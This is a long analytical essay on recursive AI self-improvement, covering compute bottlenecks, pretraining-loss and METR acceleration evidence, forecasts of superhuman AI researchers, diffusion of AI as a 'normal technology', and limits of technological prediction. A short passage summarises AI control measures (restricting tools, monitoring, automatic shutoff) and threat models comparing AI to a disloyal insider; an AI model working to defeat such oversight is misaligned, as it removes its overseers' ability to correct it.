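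In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September, Ramez Naam (2026) used Cunningham and colleagues' model and concluded that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on their own figures. Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is usually optimistic about technology and foresaw the fall in the price of solar power. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

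Naam's multiple deserves less attention than his point that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace if each advance is harder than the last. AI could then write nearly all of a company's code without the company progressing any faster. The steep rise in Anthropic's automation figures doesn't rule this out.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes only one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by just under half, and further savings must come almost entirely from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that a computer can check quickly, and some of those have limited room for further gains. For example, code that already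 uses chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback loops that Naam's calculation and the simple equation leave out. Better AI speeds up research in other industries, including those that make chips, and it raises economic output, which pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other fields. The six years start from full automation, which nobody has achieved, and the extra loops require factories and power stations, so they run more slowly than the software loop. Still, with these loops included, a software loop with an *r* a little below 1 could be part of an explosion.

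### The shortage of computing power

AI researchers need computers for their experiments as well as ideas, and a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. Economists describe such cases with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, formula. It has the same form as the one Hanson used to combine farming with hunting. Let *C* be the computing power available for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, with both starting at 1. If they carry equal weight, the speed of research is

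(½*C*ᵖ + ½*L*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* describes how easily *C* and *L* can substitute for each other. When *p* is negative, research needs some of both. If *C* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, *L*ᵖ approaches zero and the speed can't exceed (½)^(1/*p*).

| AI labour | Speed if *p* = −1 | Speed if *p* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 10.4 |
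| Unlimited | 2 | 32 |

How much AI labour can speed up research without more chips depends heavily on the exponent *p*. With *p* at −1, research would get at most twice as fast, however many AI systems worked on it. With *p* at −0.2, it could get up to 32 times as fast, and at that limit a year's work would take less than two weeks. The two cases look fairly similar when AI labour has grown only tenfold, so experience of moderate automation is a poor guide to the limit.

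Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the exponent from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version of the model, labour easily replaces computing power, but it can hardly do so at all in a version where useful experiments get bigger as the leading models do. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

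Forecasters can reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers have to test each idea on a model as large as the one they plan to release, the number of chips limits the number of tests, however clever the researchers are. They could still choose their tests better, and an AI system that could tell which experiments were worth running would save a lot of computing time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Nobody knows well how quickly AI will take over those tasks or how quickly bottlenecks will slow progress.

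### Falling loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement that seemed to show AI research speeding itself up. AI companies train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems and following instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, so a lower loss is better.

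In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on text from its own code. He wanted AI companies to use the measure to agree on limits. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training data, would predict a slowdown.

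The figures show a sharp break, but not that AI caused it. A pseudonymous commenter offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have solved a technical problem, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it already had. The commenter doesn't insist on this explanation, but thinks it should be the default unless another proves better.

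The multiple of seven is also high largely because the earlier line is so flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with equal losses, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall.

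The measurement is also open to doubt, because OpenAI used a small sample of text and changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows a falling loss curve for Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. Curves from several companies would help to show whether such a break is specific to OpenAI, though different companies' losses are hard to compare directly.

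Broader measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing out longer answers. If so, a model could get much better at predicting text without its scores on these measures rising equally fast.

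### Faster scores at Anthropic

The indexes did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of capability, then tested how well each fit predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. People invented these models before AI agents could do much research.

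The best evidence of the loop itself comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's internal capability index, and since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year. METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

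Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The missing material includes the reasons for thinking that faster growth in computing power wasn't responsible. Most tests in the index also have clear goals and easily verified answers, and progress on them may not carry over to work that is harder to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

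Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's assessment shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy. That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as before, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But AI companies have been adding chips throughout this period, so METR's finding is little evidence of what would happen if computing power stayed fixed.

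In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause, which is that Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up only once, and by about the same factor. A late start would explain both the size and the suddenness of Anthropic's change, whereas help from steadily improving AI should produce a more gradual one. This explanation fits less well with METR's guess that AI's share of the extra speed grew during 2026, but that guess rests partly on evidence that isn't public.

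The computer scientist Narayanan argues that people read too much into Anthropic's figures on how much research its systems do unaided, because automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and automating a process need not speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. They release new versions somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that their users are much better off. Narayanan expects people to remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to hand over because it is hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who all rely on similar models will have similar ideas. Software teams are an imperfect comparison, since a company that improves its AI also improves the tool it works with, but they do show that AI can take over a large share of tasks without a comparable increase in the rate of progress.

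### The forecasts of November

Despite these doubts, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has moved its predicted dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

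METR's assessment influenced them more than anything else. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
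| Extend Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Use only those runs of the earlier model that reach 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. The first and last both depend on METR's estimate, and two of the others extrapolate from what AI companies report about themselves. Lifland and colleagues' model also failed badly, and they have only tentative explanations of why. Keeping the runs that happen to match the new figure doesn't fix whatever was wrong with the model. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

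The first three methods also extend past trends, although the causal argument was supposed to make this unnecessary. None of them includes further acceleration from automation. They give early dates because recent progress has been fast, and would do so even if *r* were below 1. Critics who complain that forecasters extrapolate from past trends are therefore right about most of these dates, but not about the argument for the loop.

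METR has found some acceleration, so Naam's claim in September that there was no sign of it now needs qualifying, but his claim that nobody had seen a runaway still stands. Two measurements in 2027 should help to separate the explanations. The first is Anthropic's scores, which should keep rising by about 29 points a year if the company merely adopted a better way of training its models, and faster if AI research is speeding itself up. The second is how much AI speeds up research. Under the CES formula with equal weights and an exponent of −1, extra labour can never make research more than twice as fast, and making it 1.7 times as fast requires nearly six times as much labour. If AI more than doubles the speed of research without an unusual increase in computing power, that version of the bottleneck is wrong.

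## From invention to widespread use

If AI research does speed itself up, the immediate result will be better models at a few companies. Hospitals, courts and factories will still have to find uses for them and change how they work. With earlier technologies, that usually took much longer than the invention itself.

### The electric factory

The standard example is the electric motor, which Paul David studied. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, retells the case. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power to the machines. The machines had to stand along the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with one large motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained very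 little. The large gains came once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and design the building around the production line.

David found that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Firms had to pay for new buildings, and they had to hire and train people differently because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Firms in many industries found the best arrangement by trial and error.

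The delay was in the use of motors, which engineers kept improving throughout. Forecasts about AI often mix up progress in the technology with progress in its use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate capability, deployment and social transformation. They think much of the disagreement about dates arises because some people mean one of these and others mean another. They cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outdo people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues think also requires deployment, was 2116.

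The wording of the two questions probably explains much of the 69-year gap, because the survey told people to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The gap is therefore probably weaker evidence for slow diffusion than it looks.

### Four steps from research to society

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread much as electricity did. They call it a normal technology, meaning that it is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will determine its own future.

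They divide the route from research to social change into four steps. Narayanan gave the examples below in slides for a World Bank conference.

| Step | What people do | Example | What slows them down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Develop new methods | Language models | Crowding around popular ideas, limited computing power |
| Innovation | Turn methods into products | A code editor with AI | Unreliable systems, knowledge nobody has written down |
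| Adoption | Decide to use a product | Individuals making simple apps | Habits, time to learn |
| Diffusion | Change organisations, norms and laws as use spreads | Extremely personalised software | Regulation, the need for many people to agree |

This resembles the linear model of innovation, except that experience with products also changes what researchers and developers do next.

Self-driving cars show how slow that feedback can be. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved through a loop in which better play produced better practice games, and within a few hours it was better than any human player. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades. Companies could expand their road tests only a little at a time because driving errors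 can kill people, a risk that chess practice doesn't carry.

People are also slow to adopt existing technology where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complicated models fail in ways their makers don't notice. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors had already worked out.

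For ordinary office work, their best evidence is a study of how much time people spend using AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that labour productivity rose by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. Even an AI that did the same work instantly would have saved at most 3.5% of working time. A larger saving would require people to use AI for other tasks, which a better model makes possible but does not guarantee.

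Their evidence on invention is thinner. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI may be such a field, since its number of papers has been doubling in under two years. They expect automation to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins.

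But they write that the rest of their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it. They can therefore accept a forecaster's prediction of an intelligence explosion in the laboratory and still deny that society would change suddenly.

### Keeping control

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same separation to control, distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. The usual fear is that growing capability brings power, and that power held by the wrong people or the wrong machine leads to loss of control. Many researchers who fear superintelligence assume that nobody can stop a capable enough system from acquiring power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining that power. Companies can restrict a system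 to the data and tools its task requires, monitor it, shut it off automatically when it crosses a set limit, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI systems, and specifying what they should do, will become a growing part of human work.

They also think that markets will mostly reward careful companies. Of four companies that developed self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies are a small sample, and cars crash in public, where customers and regulators can see them. If a company uses an AI system only for its own research, the system has no customers who could leave, and the company may not need a licence for it.

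The AI Futures Project accepts these methods for early systems. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares them with ordinary computer security, which works against common criminals but not against a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies also have to ask whether their own staff are loyal, however good their passwords are. Which comparison fits depends on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will rarely do much better than people using AI. They give election forecasting as an example, arguing that trained teams already predict elections about as well as chance allows. The AI Futures Project replies that someone writing in 1980, before researchers identified a small group of much better forecasters, would have put that limit at the level of professional pundits.

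### Access is not use

Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to clear up misunderstandings in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). One of their main points is that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

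Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to reasoning automatically when needed, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a success for the patient work of building products. But it is also a little awkward for them, because one change to the software largely removed a barrier that had lasted for most of a year, and users didn't have to learn anything. Some barriers to adoption are evidently just bad design, which a company can fix much faster than a hospital can rewrite its procedures.

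They also explain why adoption feels faster than they think it is. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and many first tried it at work or at a friend's house. Now a new AI feature is available as soon as people hear about it, so they have to keep deciding whether to use it, and they usually decide not to.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. In a footnote, however, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research therefore bears on their view of society too, and METR has since found some acceleration.

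### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract and training sessions, while a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a question into a chatbot. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because AI can follow instructions in ordinary language, it fits into existing work much as a paralegal fits into a law office.

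The electric motor was different, because no worker could install one without the owner's permission. But surveys of the same profession have produced very different results. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys presumably differed in their questions and respondents, so neither figure is strong evidence. And a hospital where doctors consult chatbots may otherwise run as before, like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old shafts.

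The project's better argument is that its forecast depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, so most other users don't matter to it. Laboratories face little regulation, their staff know the tools well, and they already use their own latest models. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, over a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the automation of research will be gradual, but argues that change can be gradual at each small step and still be steep overall.

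A capable AI could also cheaply do most of the work of adopting a new technology, such as redesigning procedures, connecting old databases, training staff and preparing documents for regulators. The AI Futures Project goes further and expects a superintelligence to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. AI would help wherever adoption is slow because it is laborious, but it would help less where many people have to agree. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. A better plan for replacing it would still need the money and agreement that earlier plans didn't get.

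The need for proof also causes some delays. The project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It therefore thinks self-driving cars took two decades because AI learned inefficiently from its data. Future systems may well learn faster. But there is roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To be 95% confident that its cars are safer than that, a company needs them to drive about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly they learned. Simulations can reduce that number only if people trust them.

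### The laboratory or the world

In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and more cheaply. Until then, automating one part of a research process will leave another as the bottleneck. They also agreed that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

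Both sides agree that present-day AI diffuses slowly, but they disagree about how developers could reach strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers need feedback from real use, which limits their pace. The *AI 2027* forecasters think that a company can reach it mostly by automating its own research. *Lab vs. Life* draws the same contrast, between superintelligence that a laboratory develops in relative isolation and progress through constant exchange with users.

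Mathematics shows how far a laboratory can get without waiting for an industry to reorganise itself. Both sides had expected that AI would still be unable to make independent scientific discoveries in early 2029, which was much too cautious, at least for mathematics. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists two results from 2026: a computer-checked AI proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician working with Claude.

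In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economist Noah Smith reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI will advance next in AI research, which resembles mathematics in that AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Much of AI research does work like that. But unlike a mathematical proof, which is finished when it checks out, a model that does well in tests may still fail in an office. This matters less if a laboratory mainly wants systems that are good at AI research, because it mainly needs them to work in its own office, where it can observe their failures every day.

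Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than forecasters expect. He doesn't think they show that AI is heading in a different direction. He also thinks the forecasters have the better record on capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, a group of people with proven forecasting skill gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

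Predicting an intelligence explosion means predicting its speed, though, so someone who is right only about the direction is wrong about the explosion. The direction matters more for deciding what to do. A society that gets the same machines in 30 years instead of three still has to decide who controls them, but it has time to correct its mistakes. Smith has likewise come to doubt that debates about AI safety should focus on whether an explosion is near.

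### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

User numbers favour the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that early users were curious people trying something new, and that the next 100 million took about a year. That slowdown didn't last, since more than a billion people now use AI. However, user numbers provide little evidence of what people have stopped doing by hand.

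Evidence about jobs seems to fit the normal-technology view better. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 essay that studies of professionals using AI generally show modest benefits, and that AI more often helps people with their work than replaces them. They named copywriters and translators among the few occupations that had already suffered substantial job losses. However, the studies tested models from early 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since.

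Companies' explanations of job cuts are a poor guide to whether AI is replacing workers. In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, the economist Quiggin (2026) examines several cases in Australia, where he works. The airline Qantas cited AI when it moved 850 jobs to India. Quiggin asks why a company would set up a new operation overseas if it expected to automate the jobs. He sees little productivity growth four years after ChatGPT's launch, and compares this with Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers had been around for about 40 years by then, roughly as long as the factories David described had to wait for productivity gains. But offices adopting AI already have computers and fast connections, so one reason for the earlier delays no longer applies.

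Weather forecasting suggests that people can adopt AI quickly even when lives are at stake. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in 2025. It could adopt the model quickly because its forecasters didn't have to change how they work. They already compared several computer models for each storm, and they still make the final decision. It also helped that they could check the model's predictions for every storm within days.

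Feedback is usually slower in medicine, but a regulator could allow for that by approving AI in stages. For example, a state could let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A doctor would have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then check a weekly sample.

Such a rule is based on patient numbers rather than years, so a popular service could pass the first two stages within weeks, much faster than the decades over which Narayanan and Kapoor measure diffusion. But acne would be an easy place to start, since the effects of a bad prescription usually appear soon and do limited harm. If a drug's side effects took five years to appear, the regulator would learn very little from 500 patients treated in a month.

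The overall pattern is uneven, and Quiggin described a similar pattern long before ChatGPT, in a 2005 review of a book by Kurzweil. He reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He could download shelves of other books in minutes, but he had waited six weeks for this one to arrive from America by sea, as his great-grandfather would have done. He concluded that people whose lives centre on computers see rapid progress everywhere, while much of the rest of the economy hardly changes. A forecaster of an intelligence explosion can accept this, because an explosion confined to AI software would leave parcel delivery unchanged for a while.

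### When slow adoption would slow the research

Slow adoption of AI limits how suddenly it can transform society. It also limits a jump in AI capability, but only if AI research depends on wide adoption for revenue, data or physical inputs.

Revenue is the most obvious link between invention and widespread use. Smith reports an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Investors will cover that cost only as long as they expect paying customers to follow. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how strongly use responds to a fall in price. A small difference in this response decides whether the industry grows or shrinks. If use doubles each time the price halves, total spending stays the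 same. If use grows 2.2-fold, customers spend 2.6 times as much after ten halvings as at the start. If it grows only 1.8-fold, they spend about a third as much.

Quiggin observes that for decades the elasticity has been close enough to one to keep information technology's share of the economy roughly constant. He currently thinks it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In that case, investors would lose most of their money and the construction of data centres would stop. The research loop would have to run on existing chips, and a shortage of computing power could hold it back.

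But this effect would take time. Companies order chips and start buildings long before customers pay for the results, so weak sales in 2027 might not reduce the supply of computing power until a year or more later. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a forecast of an explosion in 2027, but stronger against a forecast for 2035, which depends on customers paying throughout the period. Coding alone might also bring in enough money. According to Epoch AI, the major AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's early success. This was well before AI had changed most workplaces.

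Getting data is less of an obstacle to automating AI research than to automating other work. Much of what a good lawyer or nurse knows is not written down, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to learn it separately in each field, sometimes in each organisation. But the work an AI company most wants to automate is its own research, so it can record how its researchers choose experiments and which choices turn out well, without waiting for anyone else to adopt its systems. It would need the cooperation of outsiders to get the same system to run a hospital. The AI Futures Project answers that ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a system that learned efficiently enough might find what it needs in them. Those conversations would include people's questions about their work, but often not how the work turned out.

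Slow institutions can affect AI research most through its physical inputs. More chips require factories, and more data centres require power stations, cables and planning permission. The firms and officials who provide these are outside the AI industry and may take years to change how they work. Their slowness will hardly matter at first if better software alone can advance the research a long way. Otherwise, the pace of an intelligence explosion will depend partly on delays such as the wait for an electricity company to connect a new data centre.

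## Forecasts that change what they predict

Every estimate of when the research loop might take off, or how fast its products would spread, assumes that people can forecast technology. Some philosophers deny this. Others accept it but point out that companies, investors and governments read forecasts and may act differently as a result.

### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, gave the classic argument against such forecasts in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks theories that claim to have found laws of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets the argument out in steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history, and the search for its laws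 is misguided. McDonough's example is Malthus, who expected mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food.

Popper found the claim about knowledge convincing in itself, since people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. He also said he could prove that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes this passage and the limits Popper put on his argument, which still allowed predictions that certain developments will happen under certain conditions.

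The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains why Popper rejected the common comparison between predicting history and predicting eclipses, which astronomers can do centuries ahead. Eclipses are predictable because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and society is neither. He also distinguished laws from trends. A trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, so it needs an explanation before anyone can rely on it.

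The warning about trends is a good objection to Vinge's hardware curve and to most of the dates in the forecasts of November 2026, but a weaker objection to the loop itself. The claim that progress will accelerate if AI does the research and *r* is above 1 is conditional, and Popper allowed conditional predictions. To put a date on it, a forecaster has to know that the conditions will hold, which is hard to know because AI companies depend on investors, chip suppliers and regulators and so are not isolated the way the solar system is.

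Popper's claim about knowledge is also ambiguous. Nobody can know the content of a discovery before making it, but people can sometimes predict how far a field will get. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted fairly accurately how many components the chips of 1975 would hold, though nobody could yet have designed those chips. Popper's argument is therefore strongest against detailed accounts of what a superintelligence would invent, which Vinge also thought nobody could foresee. It also counts against confident sceptics, because someone who says that machines won't be able to do AI research for fifty years is predicting what researchers will fail to discover.

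The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi recently made a related argument in a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. She said that nobody can specify how a machine would build machines smarter than people, because people don't know how to build them either, and that if they did, they would have built them already. She concluded that such forecasts are "purely speculative" and give no rational basis for concern.

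In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Olle Häggström (2026), a mathematician at the same institute, argues that this would rule out far too much. He points out that the only fact about AI in the argument is that the technology doesn't exist yet, so the argument would apply equally to other future technologies. Economists would have to stop forecasting growth, since they expect most of it to come from new technology. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, and in August 1939 he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him about nuclear weapons. By Hattiangadi's standard, Häggström says, Rutherford's dismissal was justified and the letter had no rational basis.

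This defeats the argument as a general rule. But the letter was reasonable partly because physicists had discovered fission by then, so it could describe a mechanism and a way to test it. Someone who predicted in 1933 that a bomb would exist within twelve years would have been right, but with almost no evidence. AI forecasters are now closer to the position physicists were in in 1939, because they can describe the loop and have begun to measure it, though they have no evidence as firm as the discovery of fission.

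Hattiangadi's premise also fits AI badly. Developers choose a training method and a measure of success, and training produces a system whose workings they often can't describe even afterwards. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, didn't need to know which moves would beat the best players. So if people don't know how a smarter machine would work, that is only weak evidence that they can't train one.

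### The bank and the wheat farmers

Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's comet without affecting its orbit. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton contrasted this with a rumour about a bank. His invented Last National Bank is sound, but its customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. No bank can repay everyone at once, so this one fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it come true. Popper called the same idea the "Oedipus effect", according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009).

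Another of Merton's examples is closer to AI. Two countries believe that war between them is inevitable, so each arms itself against the other until war becomes likely. Merton warned that whoever predicted the war will cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start.

A forecast can also defeat itself. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy". *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses a standard example in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and falling prices. Farmers believe the prediction and plant less wheat, so the glut never comes. McDonough thinks Marx did something similar on a larger scale, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and change their practices before the workers revolted.

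A forecaster can sometimes allow for these reactions. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that, under certain assumptions, there is always a public forecast that will come true after people have reacted to it. Suppose somebody announces that an intelligence explosion is *F* years away. If short forecasts attract investment, the actual wait might be 3 + ½*F* years. If they make people cautious, it might be 9 − ½*F* years. In both cases, a forecast of six years would come true. But suppose governments would ban the research if the forecast were under five years, delaying the explosion for 20 years, and would otherwise do nothing, so that it took three years. Then no forecast would come true.

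| Published forecast | Actual wait if short forecasts attract investment | Actual wait if they cause caution | Actual wait if they cause a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| 6 years | 6 years | 6 years | 3 years |
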